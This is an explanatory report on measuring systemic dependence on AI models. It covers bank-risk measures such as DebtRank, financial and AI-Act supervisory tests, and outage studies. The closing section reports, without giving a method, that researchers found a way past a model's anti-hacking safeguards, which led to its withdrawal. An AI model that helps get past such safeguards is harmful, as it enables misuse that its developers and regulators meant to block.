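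The score also doesn't reflect how much society uses AI. Suppose M serves 30% of the hospitals that use AI to write discharge letters. If one hospital in ten uses AI for this, M's failure affects 3% of all hospitals. If they all do, it affects 30%, even though M's share of the AI market is the same. Counting all hospitals in the denominator, including those that use no AI, fixes this. It also allows a cutoff based on how many services could fail together before the harm became unacceptable.

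### How DebtRank spreads partial distress

The Basel score doesn't measure how trouble spreads from one institution to another. *DebtRank* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) proposed a measure that follows this spread link by link. Older network models passed on losses only after a bank had defaulted. DebtRank also passes on the effects of a bank that has weakened but is still operating, which makes it useful for studying an AI model that keeps running but gives worse answers.

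Each link has an impact between 0 and 1:

impact of i on j = min(1, amount j loses if i defaults ÷ j's capital)

If a bank has capital of $10 million and has lent $4 million to a borrower, the borrower's impact on it is 0.4. Each bank also has a level of distress, h, from 0 (healthy) to 1 (in default). The calculation starts by putting one or more banks in distress, then repeats this update:

new h of j = min(1, old h of j + sum, over banks i that have just become distressed, of (impact of i on j × h of i))

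A newly distressed bank passes on its distress at the next step and then becomes inactive, which means its own distress can still rise but it passes on no more. The calculation stops when no bank has anything left to pass on. DebtRank is the distress added since the start, with each bank weighted by its share of the network's economic value.

The rule that each bank passes on distress only once keeps loops from counting the same distress repeatedly. Suppose two banks lend to each other, each link has an impact of 1, and one bank starts with distress of 0.1. Without the rule, the same 0.1 would go back and forth, adding to both banks' distress on every trip until both were in default. Deleting the loop would also prevent this, but it would remove real links.

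Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to 22 institutions that borrowed heavily from the US Federal Reserve during the financial crisis. Early in the crisis, a default by one of them would have put 8% of the network's value in distress on average. At the peak, the average was 52%, and many institutions could each affect more than 70% of the value while holding less than 10% of the assets. An institution's DebtRank was only weakly correlated with its size, at below 0.4.

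Those results should be treated with caution, as the researchers acknowledge. They didn't know what the institutions had lent one another, so they estimated the links from shareholdings. They also increased the impacts as the institutions' stock market values fell. Part of the rise in DebtRank therefore comes directly from falling share prices, which weakens the researchers' case for using it as an early warning.

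### A model that gets worse without stopping

The same steps work for a base model once the impacts are suitably defined. For M, the note service and the discharge agent in the invented hospital, distress can be defined as the share of previously correct results that are now wrong.

An update makes M fail on 20% of the requests it used to handle correctly. Software in the note service catches half of the new errors, so M's impact on the service is 0.5. Staff catch half of the bad notes before the agent uses them, so the note service's impact on the agent is also 0.5. The agent also calls M directly to plan its work, and M's direct impact on the agent is 0.2.

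| Step | M | Note service | Discharge agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% × 0.5 = 10% | 20% × 0.2 = 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 4% + 10% × 0.5 = 9% |

If the agent's work is worth 60% of the total and the notes 40%, DebtRank is 0.6 × 9% + 0.4 × 10%, or 9.4%. M has no value of its own here because nobody uses it directly. Terminal loss would again be zero.

The 9% figure is correct only if M's two routes to the agent spoil different letters. If every letter the direct route spoils was already wrong because of a bad note, the figure is 5%. DebtRank also assumes that twice as many errors do twice as much harm, up to the limit of 1. Harm may grow faster than that in a hospital, where staff who can catch five bad notes a day may not be able to catch half of 200.

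The rule against passing on distress twice can also miss real harm. Suppose the example also includes the hospital wards, with an impact of 0.5 from the agent. At step 3 the agent passes on half of its first 4%, so the wards get 2%. The agent receives another 5% after its turn and passes none of it on. The wards' true figure is half of the agent's total 9%, or 4.5%.

Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, corrected this by letting each bank pass on every new increase in its distress:

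new h of j = min(1, old h of j + sum, over all i, of (impact of i on j × latest increase in h of i))

A bank that has defaulted passes on its final increase in losses and then stops. The two versions give the same result when only one route connects the initial problem to each bank it affects. Otherwise, the original version gives a loss equal to or smaller than the new one's. For 183 European banks, the new version gave losses 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as the original's.

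The new version lets distress go round a loop repeatedly, and the strength of the links determines whether it dies out. If the note service and the agent depended on each other with impacts of 0.5, a 10% problem in the note service would settle at 13.3% there and 6.7% in the agent. With impacts of 1, it would grow until both had failed completely. Bardoscia and colleagues show that for many connected points, the outcome depends on the largest eigenvalue of the table of impacts, which standard software can calculate. The shock fades if this number is below 1, and at least one bank defaults if it is above 1.

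Anyone mapping dependence on an AI model should first check whether errors travel around the loop. An agent that learns from its own faulty letters may keep adding new mistakes, but one that only sends the same file back may not. If the impact values are right and the errors on different routes don't overlap, the original DebtRank gives a reasonable low estimate and the corrected version a reasonable high one.

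Measuring the impacts is the hard part. A vendor could replace some of M's answers with wrong ones in a test copy of the note service and count the bad notes that come out. It would have to repeat the test after changing its checks, because better checks reduce the impact even if M stays the same.

### What CoVaR and SRISK need

CoVaR and SRISK estimate a bank's systemic importance from market prices. CoVaR measures how large the financial system's losses could be in bad conditions when a particular bank is in trouble. Researchers usually compare this with the losses when the bank is in its normal state. These estimates require a long record of market returns that includes periods of stress.

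SRISK estimates how much capital a bank would lack after a severe fall in the stock market. It requires the bank's debt, its market value and an estimate of how far its shares would fall with the market.

None of these figures exists for a base model. M has no share price or debt of its own, and the shares of a company like Alphabet also reflect advertising and other businesses. Even if a company sold only one model, its share price would reflect what investors expected to earn rather than the losses to hospitals if the model failed. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision chose its 13 figures partly because it considers this approach more robust than methods that rely on a few market variables.

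### The AI Industrial Vulnerability Index

The Basel score is an average, so a low figure in one category can offset a high one in another. Averaging makes little sense for inputs that are all necessary. *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) uses a different method to measure how exposed makers of foundation models are to shortages of inputs. Its AI Industrial Vulnerability Index covers chips and computing, energy, capital, talent and data.

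The method comes from the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, which takes its name from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. One missing part can ruin the whole product, however good the others are. The index therefore multiplies:

index = 1 − (1 − V₁)^α₁ × (1 − V₂)^α₂ × … × (1 − V₅)^α₅

V is an input's vulnerability, from 0 to 1, and α is its weight. The weights add up to 1.

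| Input | Vulnerability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.854 | 0.40 |
| Energy | 0.900 | 0.30 |
| Capital | 0.525 | 0.15 |
| Talent | 0.537 | 0.10 |
| Data | 0.293 | 0.05 |

The published index, based on data up to November 2025, is 0.82. The figures in the table give 0.81, and a weighted average of the same figures would be 0.76. The index and the average differ much more when an input runs out. If energy's vulnerability rose to 1, the average would rise only to 0.79, but the index would reach 1.

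The weights deserve less confidence than the formula. An AI model suggested them under the researchers' supervision, no panel of outside experts has reviewed them, and the paper calls them preliminary. The paper reports that using equal weights throughout lowers the index from 0.82 to 0.55, but its component scores give 0.59 for that case, and rounding can't explain the difference.

Pirrone and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations in which they varied the underlying measurements by up to 20%. With their chosen weights, 95% of the results fell between 0.76 and 0.87. The simulations kept those weights fixed, and the result with equal weights lies far outside this range. Most of the uncertainty about the index therefore comes from the choice of weights.

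Two of the energy score's three indicators reach the maximum whenever AI's energy use and emissions grow faster than the world's totals, even if AI's share of those totals is small. The third, on energy efficiency, was zero. When the researchers left it out because they had low confidence in it, energy's vulnerability became 1, and so did the whole index.

They read this as stronger evidence of an energy bottleneck. But under their formula, it means the industry can't produce any models, and all six developers in the study had released or announced leading models since that September. This result is better evidence that the indicators reach their maximum too easily. The data score is also questionable because it depends mostly on how well current models do on a set of benchmarks. Harder benchmarks would make training data look scarcer even if the supply stayed the same.

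The index covers only what the industry needs, and Pirrone and colleagues leave what depends on its products to future work. Multiplication is still right for a service that needs several things at once to run. If the discharge agent needs M, a cloud host and a gateway, and each works 99% of the time independently of the others, the agent has all three only 97% of the time, whereas averaging would give 99%.

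### Where the analogy with banks fails

Much of the mathematics of bank risk depends on balance sheets. DebtRank divides a possible loss by the capital available to absorb it, and Bardoscia and colleagues derive their update rule from the accounting identity that links a bank's assets, debts and capital. A hospital using an AI model has no capital that absorbs wrong answers. Staff checks and fallbacks do a similar job, but no accounting standard covers how to measure them, and they can weaken without anyone recording a loss. Large banks must publish the 13 figures behind their scores, whereas the nearest equivalents for base models are mostly in providers' private logs.

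AI models also differ from banks in that they can be copied. A bank needs capital to take over a failed competitor's loans, but a cloud host can copy M's weights at almost no cost. If M's owner agrees and the new host has enough chips, M can return soon after the first host fails, so a score based on M's market share would overstate the damage from an outage. But copying makes a fault in the weights worse, because some copies may stay in use after the provider withdraws the original.

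The list of important banks changes slowly. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks*, published in November 2025, used data from the end of 2024 and named the same 29 banks as the year before. According to 第一财经, the 2026 list also has the same 29, with only BNP Paribas and Japan's MUFG changing buckets. With so few changes, 11-month-old data do little harm. OpenRouter's rankings can change within a week, so an annual score could describe models that hardly anyone still used. Scoring providers or model families every month would work better than scoring versions every year.

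Banks can also lower their scores by reducing their activity shortly before a reporting date, which is called window dressing. The Basel Committee (2026) published final measures against it in October and opened a consultation on the scoring method. A model provider could likewise lower a score by moving traffic to another version for a week, so a score for AI should use averages over the whole reporting period.

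The most serious difference is how harm spreads. DebtRank follows money that one bank owes another. *Identifying Systemically Important Companies by Using the Credit Network* extends network measures to ordinary companies, but its links are still credit relationships. An AI error can spread through a model's outputs, for example when the model recommends the same wrong dose to two hospitals that have never dealt with each other. A dependency graph can represent this if both hospitals rely on M.

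DebtRank can't represent two separately trained models that make the same mistake, because no link joins them and so it passes nothing from one to the other. Banks can also fail together because they hold the same assets, and Bardoscia and colleagues treat overlapping holdings as a separate channel of contagion. Supervisors can find such overlaps by comparing what banks own, but for AI models they have to compare the models' answers.

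## Official tests for critical technology providers

Several authorities already test whether a technology supplier is important enough to supervise directly. Most of these tests come from finance. To apply them, regulators can demand private records, such as banks' contracts, and a supplier that meets the test takes on legal duties. Most of the tests assess companies rather than models, which makes them less useful for measuring dependence on a particular AI model.

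### The Financial Stability Board's four considerations

The Financial Stability Board can't impose duties on anyone, but its October 2025 report sets out what an authority would need to know about AI suppliers. It names four considerations: criticality, concentration, substitutability and systemic relevance. The risk to the whole system comes from their combination when a service fails, and none of them necessarily creates that risk alone.

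Suppose 40 of a country's 100 banks use the base model M. Thirty use it to summarise meetings, and ten use it to screen payments, a critical function. Seven of those ten have a working fallback, so an outage would stop payment screening at three banks. If the three are small savings banks, an outage would barely affect the country, but if they hold half of its deposits, M is systemically relevant, even though the share of banks using it is 40% in both cases.

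The Board proposes several indicators for each consideration. These are the most useful for a base model:

| Consideration | Indicator | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Number of critical applications that rely on outside AI | Banks' registers of suppliers and their plans for surviving a crisis |
| Concentration | Number of critical AI services that rely on one provider, or on closely connected ones | Supervisors, who combine many banks' records |
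| Substitutability | Cost and time of switching; price and performance of rival services | Banks for the first; public rankings and price lists for the second |
| Systemic relevance | Number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on outside AI, and their share of the sector's assets | Supervisory records |

Another proposed indicator is the share of a bank's purchased software that relies on AI. It would help find banks that depend on M through a vendor, but it doesn't identify which model the software uses.

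The indicator closest to reach is the number of institutions that use each of the most common pre-trained models. The Board lists it under a different heading, market correlations, because banks that use similar models may buy and sell at the same time. To collect it, every bank would have to name its models, including those inside products it has bought. The Board calls the indicator a proxy because there are no direct measures yet of how AI models interact in markets. It also says there is still little evidence that AI has caused markets to move together. The count could also show how many banks would have to act if M turned out to have a dangerous flaw, though the Board doesn't stress this use.

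Authorities are far from collecting all this. The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many authorities ask firms about outside AI suppliers, but only a few try to identify which services are critical, and those few tend to accept the firms' own ratings. The Board found little evidence that anyone assesses substitutability in depth.

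That last gap matters most, because the easy indicators of substitutability can mislead. Public rankings may show five models that perform as well as M at a similar price, but a bank that needs six months to retest its payment screening can't switch to any of them next week.

### The first step of the European test

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It allows the three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets to designate a technology supplier as critical. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) specifies the two-step test for doing so. The first step is numerical, and a supplier must pass every part of it.

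Only services that support a firm's "critical or important functions" count, so a supplier that only helped insurers write newsletters would score zero, even if every insurer in Europe used it. The table applies the first step to M's provider in an invented market of 200 insurers.

| Requirement | Threshold | M's provider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms of one type that it supports | 10% | 30 of 200 insurers, or 15% | Pass |
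| Those firms' share of the assets held by all firms of that type | 10% | 22% | Pass |
| Systemically important banks that it supports | One global bank, three national ones, or one national bank with a very high score | One global bank | Pass |
| Other systemic firms that it supports | One exchange, clearing house or similar body, or three firms of other types | Two insurers | Fail |
| Firms of one type that can't easily leave | 10% with no alternative supplier, or 10% that would find it "highly difficult" to move | 8% and 11% | Pass |

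M's provider doesn't meet the test because it supports only two systemic insurers, and the test requires three. The authorities therefore can't designate it as critical on their own initiative, no matter how badly a failure would hurt its 30 customers.

Unlike the bank scores in the previous section, these percentages would rise if AI use grew across the economy, because the denominator counts every firm of that type in the European Union, including those that don't use AI. A competitor's exit wouldn't change the threshold.

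But the same denominator makes it harder for small suppliers to qualify, even when nobody can replace them. M's provider needs 20 insurers that can't easily leave, which is two-thirds of its 30 customers. A supplier with 120 customers would need only one in six. A specialist with 19 customers would fail even if none of them had an alternative, because it serves only 9.5% of insurers.

A supplier can also fail if it serves only a few very large firms. If two insurers held 40% of the industry's assets and both ran their claims departments on one model, the model's supplier would easily pass the test of assets but fail the test of numbers, because the two insurers would be only 1% of firms.

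### Judgment and data in the second step

In the second step, the authorities assess factors that are hard to express as a percentage. They consider how severely an interruption would affect the firms identified in the first step, how critical the service is to those firms' work, and whether the firms depend on one another. They also check whether the supplier relies on the same subcontractors as other suppliers. For AI, the subcontractor check could reveal that several software vendors send their work to M.

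Most of the data come from registers that financial firms must keep. These registers describe each firm's contracts for technology services, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the announcement of the first list by ESMA, the securities authority. The authorities use the registers for every part of the test, including substitutability, so the result depends partly on what each firm reported about its ability to switch. They may also use any other data they hold.

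Contracts are better evidence than product announcements, and no outside researcher could assemble so many of them. But they don't fully record dependence on models. A bank that downloads an open-weight model may have no contract with its developer, as Airbnb had none with Alibaba. The Financial Stability Board warns that pre-trained models often bring third-party risk without a formal contract. If a bank's supplier replaces M with another model, the bank's contract with that supplier may stay the same.

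The data can also be old. The rules let the authorities use information they received by the end of the previous year, so a list published in November may be based on records more than ten months old, which is a long time for AI models.

### Nineteen providers and no AI developer

The three authorities published their first list of 19 companies on 18 November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as large cloud companies, data centres, network providers and sellers of technology made for finance. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names eight, among them Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and Tata Consultancy Services.

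A year later, no specialist AI developer had joined them. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), published on 3 December, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were not on the list. At a conference in Paris the day before, officials had said that such companies would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but gave no timetable. (DORA lets a supplier ask for designation, so an interested company needn't wait for the authorities to act.)

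The absence of AI developers doesn't show that European finance could do without them. One likely reason for their absence is that only critical functions count. In the British survey discussed earlier, firms rated just 12% of their uses of base models as highly material, and the Financial Stability Board found limited use of generative AI for critical work. Another possible reason is that banks often use a model through a cloud company, which is the provider named in the contract. The Regulation requires the authorities to assess subcontractors too, but they can do so only if the bank's records include them.

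Designation gives the authorities power over the supplier itself. One authority becomes the supplier's lead overseer and can request information, inspect premises, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties. Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. The power to request information may be the most useful for measuring dependence, since it could give the authorities access to a model provider's logs.

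### The British test

Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Britain's Treasury may designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. The regime has no numerical threshold, but the Treasury must consider how much the services matter to essential activities, and how many and what kinds of firms use them.

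HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced the first four designations, which took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover the European or British arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Treasury gathered evidence and consulted the companies and the financial regulators before deciding. It set no limit on how many suppliers it may add.

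The main advantage of this approach is its flexibility. The Treasury could designate a small supplier whose model screens payments for three giant banks, even though that supplier would fail the European test for having too few customers. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the result. Anyone with the registers could recalculate the first step of the European test, but two people with the same evidence might disagree about what threatens confidence in the financial system.

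The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* reports a Treasury finding that two-thirds of British firms rely on the same four cloud companies. This is the only figure in public reports, and it is a weak guide because it doesn't show how much depends on any one of the four or separate critical work from email.

The regime's rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply only to designated suppliers, so for 18 months they applied to nobody, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). The four designated companies must now follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. These rules are similar to the broad principles that bind financial firms. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial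 Conduct Authority share oversight and can make and enforce further rules.

In a report on AI in financial services earlier in 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate AI suppliers, as well as cloud companies, as critical third parties where the financial sector depends on them (Financial Institutions News, *Government announces first critical third party designations*, 2026). The July designations included no specialist AI developer, though Lewis Silkin expects more designations to follow (*UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026).

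Supervising the cloud companies covers only part of the risk from AI. If regulators make Amazon's data centres more reliable, a bank that uses Claude through Bedrock will suffer fewer outages but get just as many wrong answers. British oversight also covers only the systemic services that a company provides to finance, which may not include a model it merely resells.

### Reach and computing power in the AI Act

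Unlike the financial rules, the European Union's AI Act classifies models. A general-purpose model can be classified as having "systemic risk" in two ways, only one of which takes into account how many people use it.

The first depends on training. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common estimate for language models is

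training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (its weights) on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, though it may argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

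The second way is a decision by the Commission, which may act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists seven criteria for this decision. Five concern the model itself: its parameters, training data, training computation, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its measured capabilities. The other two are the model's reach among businesses and its number of registered end users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

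A model that passes the computing threshold is presumed to be in the category unless its developer successfully objects. Passing 10,000 business users settles only one of the seven criteria, so the Commission still has to decide whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

Tests based on computing power and reach also identify different models. If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and never sold it, the Act would presume systemic risk although nothing depended on the model. An older model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations might be used by 50,000 European businesses and stay outside the category until the Commission acted. Computing power is a rough guide to what a model can do, so it relates more to hazard, while reach indicates how far a fault would spread. A regulator concerned with both hazard and spread is therefore right to collect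 both measures.

The count of business users has serious weaknesses as a measure of dependence, however. A vendor that serves 500 hospitals might count as one registered user of M, while 500 cafés that use M to write menus would count as 500. A firm that registered for a trial and never returned might count as much as one that can't work without the model. If the developer publishes the weights, businesses can run the model without registering, so the count would miss them.

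The threshold of 10,000 is also low for a union with millions of businesses. It can separate niche models from popular ones, but every major commercial model probably passes it, so it can't help rank them. A better count would include the customers of each business user and record which of them use the model for critical work.

A developer whose model enters the category by either route must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties are better suited than the financial rules to the risk of a shared error or disposition, because the financial rules focus on keeping services running.

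### The European Central Bank on shared providers

The European Central Bank published the most recent official analysis in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*. In the foreword, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote that relying heavily on a few outside suppliers increases operational risk for companies and public authorities. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) discusses the subject at length in the same issue.

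According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the ECB found that a common technology can expose institutions to the same risks even when they use it for different tasks. For example, one bank may use M to assess borrowers and another may use it to detect fraud. An outage would clearly affect both, since they would lose M at the same moment. It is less certain that an error would affect both, because a fault that makes M misjudge small businesses' accounts may not affect how well it detects stolen cards.

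The analysis also identifies an exposure that supplier registers don't record. Banks lend to companies whose businesses AI is changing, and they can lose money if those companies fail to repay. Even a bank that used no AI could have losses if many of its borrowers ran their operations on M. Finding this exposure would require a map of the borrowers' dependencies. The map would need to distinguish companies that rely on a model from companies that compete with it, since an outage would hurt the first group and might help the second.

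Such a map would be hard to draw from current statistics. About 20% of businesses in the European Union used some form of AI in 2025, about 6.5 percentage points more than a year earlier, but this figure doesn't show whose model they used or for what. EconoTimes reports that the surveys behind the analysis are not directly comparable, because they use different definitions of AI, different questions and different kinds of firm. The analysis recommends better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical suppliers. Its evidence is enough to support both recommendations, but it includes no measurement of how often banks that share a model fail together.

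### How the tests compare

| Test | Unit | Main source of data | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board's indicators | Service, model or provider | Surveys, supervisory records and public data | None | None; authorities may adopt them |
| DORA | Provider or its corporate group | Financial firms' registers of contracts | Shares of at least 10%, plus systemic customers, then judgment | Information requests, inspections, recommendations and possible penalties |
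| British regime | Provider | Evidence gathered by the Treasury and regulators | Disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence | Joint oversight and binding rules |
| AI Act, computing power | Model | Developer's notification | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Model | Developer's figures and the Commission's own evidence | No fixed total; 10,000 business users creates a presumption of high market impact | The same duties, if the Commission designates the model |

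An organisation that must make its own measurement can use parts of several rows. DORA has the best denominator and the clearest rule for counting only critical work. The AI Act has the right unit for errors and dispositions. The British regime can cover a small supplier that nobody can replace. The Financial Stability Board's list includes the cost and time of switching.

### Hospitals and other services outside finance

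DORA and the British regime count only financial firms, so M could write every hospital discharge letter in Europe without raising its provider's score under either. The AI Act covers all sectors, but it counts a hospital as one business user at most, and a prescription checker in the hospital's pharmacy adds nothing to the total.

A health ministry could adapt the European test fairly easily by replacing insurers with hospitals, assets with beds, and systemically important banks with the hospitals that treat most of a region's emergencies. It would also need a rule for deciding which functions are critical, and a register in which every hospital lists the suppliers those functions depend on.

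The ministry would also have to measure reliance by model rather than by vendor. Suppose 100 of a country's 400 hospitals rely on M for critical work, and they buy it inside products from four vendors with 25 hospitals each. Each vendor supports 6.25% of hospitals, which is below a 10% threshold, but M supports 25%. A register that covered only vendors would list no critical supplier, so each vendor would have to disclose its base model and host, and report when it changed either.

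The number of beds is a poor measure of potential harm, since a small children's hospital may be the only place in the country that performs a certain operation. The ministry could follow the British approach and use its judgment to add such hospitals, as long as it published its reasons.

The substitutability figure would be the least reliable. If 48 of the 400 hospitals said they had no alternative to M, that 12% would pass the threshold. But a hospital that has never tried to switch is only guessing, and some of the other 52 that use M may be relying on a fallback that doesn't work.

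## Testing how easily a model can be replaced

The person who reports a firm's fallbacks to its supervisor may not know that the instructions staff wrote for M work badly on another model, N. Firms also have a reason to report optimistically, since admitting that a critical service has no substitute can bring closer supervision. Outages, model withdrawals or retirements, and planned switching drills can show whether a fallback works.

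### Comparing dependents with non-dependents

An outage takes a model away from everyone who uses it, usually without warning, so it works as an unplanned experiment. The output of organisations that depend on the model may fall during the outage for other reasons, such as a holiday. Similar organisations that don't use the model show roughly how much output would have changed anyway.

Suppose two similar groups of hospitals each normally complete 100 discharge letters an hour, one using M and the other writing them by hand. During an outage of M, the first group's output falls to 70 and the second's to 95.

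effect = (100 − 70) − (100 − 95) = 25 points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the outage, both groups' output would have changed by the same amount. The researcher can test this by repeating the calculation for days when M was working. If it often gives 25 on those days too, the result is weak evidence of the outage's effect. The method also assumes that the outage doesn't affect the comparison hospitals. If they use N, and M's customers switch to N and overload it, their output will fall too and the estimate will be too low.

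The 25 points measure lost output, and working out how easily M can be replaced also requires usage data. If M normally produces 40 of the 100 letters, staff and fallbacks replaced about 15 of those 40, or 38%. If it normally produces 25, they replaced none. An effect of zero could mean that the fallback worked or that hardly anyone relied on M.

The hours after the outage matter too, because dependents may catch up. A late discharge letter does little harm if the hospital sends it that evening, but a late prescription check may be useless. It can also be hard to tell when an outage has ended. OpenAI (2026) describes a failure on 23 July in which services recovered at 11:16 a.m. Pacific time, then failed again when an infrastructure provider's automatic defences disrupted traffic. They did not fully recover until 2:26 p.m.

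### ChatGPT outages and stock trading

*Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024), an early example of this approach, used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors relied on the tool. According to Singapore Management University, where the study began, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023.

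The researchers couldn't see which investors used ChatGPT, so they compared stocks that gave investors more or less reason to consult it. Trading volume fell more for companies that had released news just before or during an outage. In the version published in 2025, Cheng and colleagues report that volume also fell more for companies with more shares held by transient institutional investors, which trade frequently. Trades moved prices less during outages, and returns varied less, which suggests that well-informed investors were trading less.

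The comparison between stocks makes the result more convincing, because a generally quiet morning would not obviously affect companies with fresh news more than others. But the study covers only eight outages, and the 6% is not ChatGPT's share of trading, since some investors may have delayed their trades. The result also describes an earlier period. A trader who loses ChatGPT today can open Claude or Gemini, so reliance on any one model may have fallen even if reliance on AI has grown.

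Later studies look at which trades investors make as well as how much they trade. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which small investors' trades began to match an AI's reading of company news soon after ChatGPT's release, and matched it less closely during outages. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (2026) describes a March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that covers outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so it is closer to how people use AI now.

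### Outages and new trading software

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026), the most detailed outage study so far, introduces a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure providers in 2025 and 2026. Wu matched outages to public records from Ethereum, a blockchain on which automated programs trade cryptocurrencies. The records show when someone releases a new trading program and when existing programs trade, so Wu could test separately whether each activity relies on the providers.

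On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level. Over the next three days it was 82%, 66% and 123%, although the last figure could be due to chance. Programs already in use kept running, and one common kind of trading ran at 99% of its usual rate during outage hours. Programmers apparently relied on AI to write the programs but not to run them.

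The comparison group came from the same accounts, which also release many contracts (programs stored on the blockchain) unrelated to trading. The number of accounts releasing contracts of any kind barely changed. Allowing for cloud failures on the same day didn't change the result. But the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%), and the records don't show which AI provider each programmer used.

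A study limited to the day of the outage would have missed the second drop, two days later. Wu attributes this drop to delays in programs that were at an earlier stage of development during the outage. Programmers should find it easier than most people to move to another provider, so the fall of a third in releases suggests that switching is harder than it looks.

Wu's results for liquidations, the forced sales of borrowers' collateral, show how an outage study can go wrong. In the main sample, liquidations during outages were only 25% of their level on nearby days. That drop can't safely be attributed to the outages. When Wu followed the same set of outages from start to finish, liquidations were already low in two of the three periods before the outage began, and the estimate for the outage itself was compatible with no change. Liquidations come in bursts when prices move, so the outages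 may have missed the bursts. Wu leaves the shortfall unexplained.

People can also be the fallback. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when the assistant went down. Similarly, a hospital can fall back on its doctors if they still write letters well, at least until it hires doctors who have never written one without M.

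### Withdrawals and retirements

Most outages end within hours, so many users wait them out, but a withdrawal forces users to find another way to work. Italy blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, and *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used difference-in-differences to measure the effect on programmers who post their work on GitHub. Italian programmers released less software on the first two business days after the block and then recovered. Their total activity on the site showed no systematic change.

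A later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), tested the method on a week in April 2022, when there was no ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) says the study found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, with some improvement among less experienced users, and notes that it covered only a short period. The quick recovery could mean that ChatGPT was easy to replace or that few programmers depended on it yet. Some Italians may also have got round the ban with tools that hide their location.

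Retirements are more common than bans, and customers usually get notice. The provider can use its logs to see how many customers moved before the deadline, where they went and how long they ran both versions side by side. But most will probably move to the same provider's next version, so an easy retirement is weak evidence that they could leave the provider.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

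In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to remove its two most advanced models from sale worldwide. Anthropic had released one, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. The other, Mythos 5, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only selected organisations could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the bypass with senior US officials.

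At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models. The directive covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't quickly separate users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

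The models came back in stages, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. On 26 June the government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, first on Anthropic's platforms and soon afterwards through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was initially cleared only for American organisations.

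Fable 5 also behaved differently after its return, because Anthropic had begun sending some cybersecurity questions and some routine coding tasks to Opus 4.8 instead. A customer who had tested Fable 5 in June would have needed to test it again in July.

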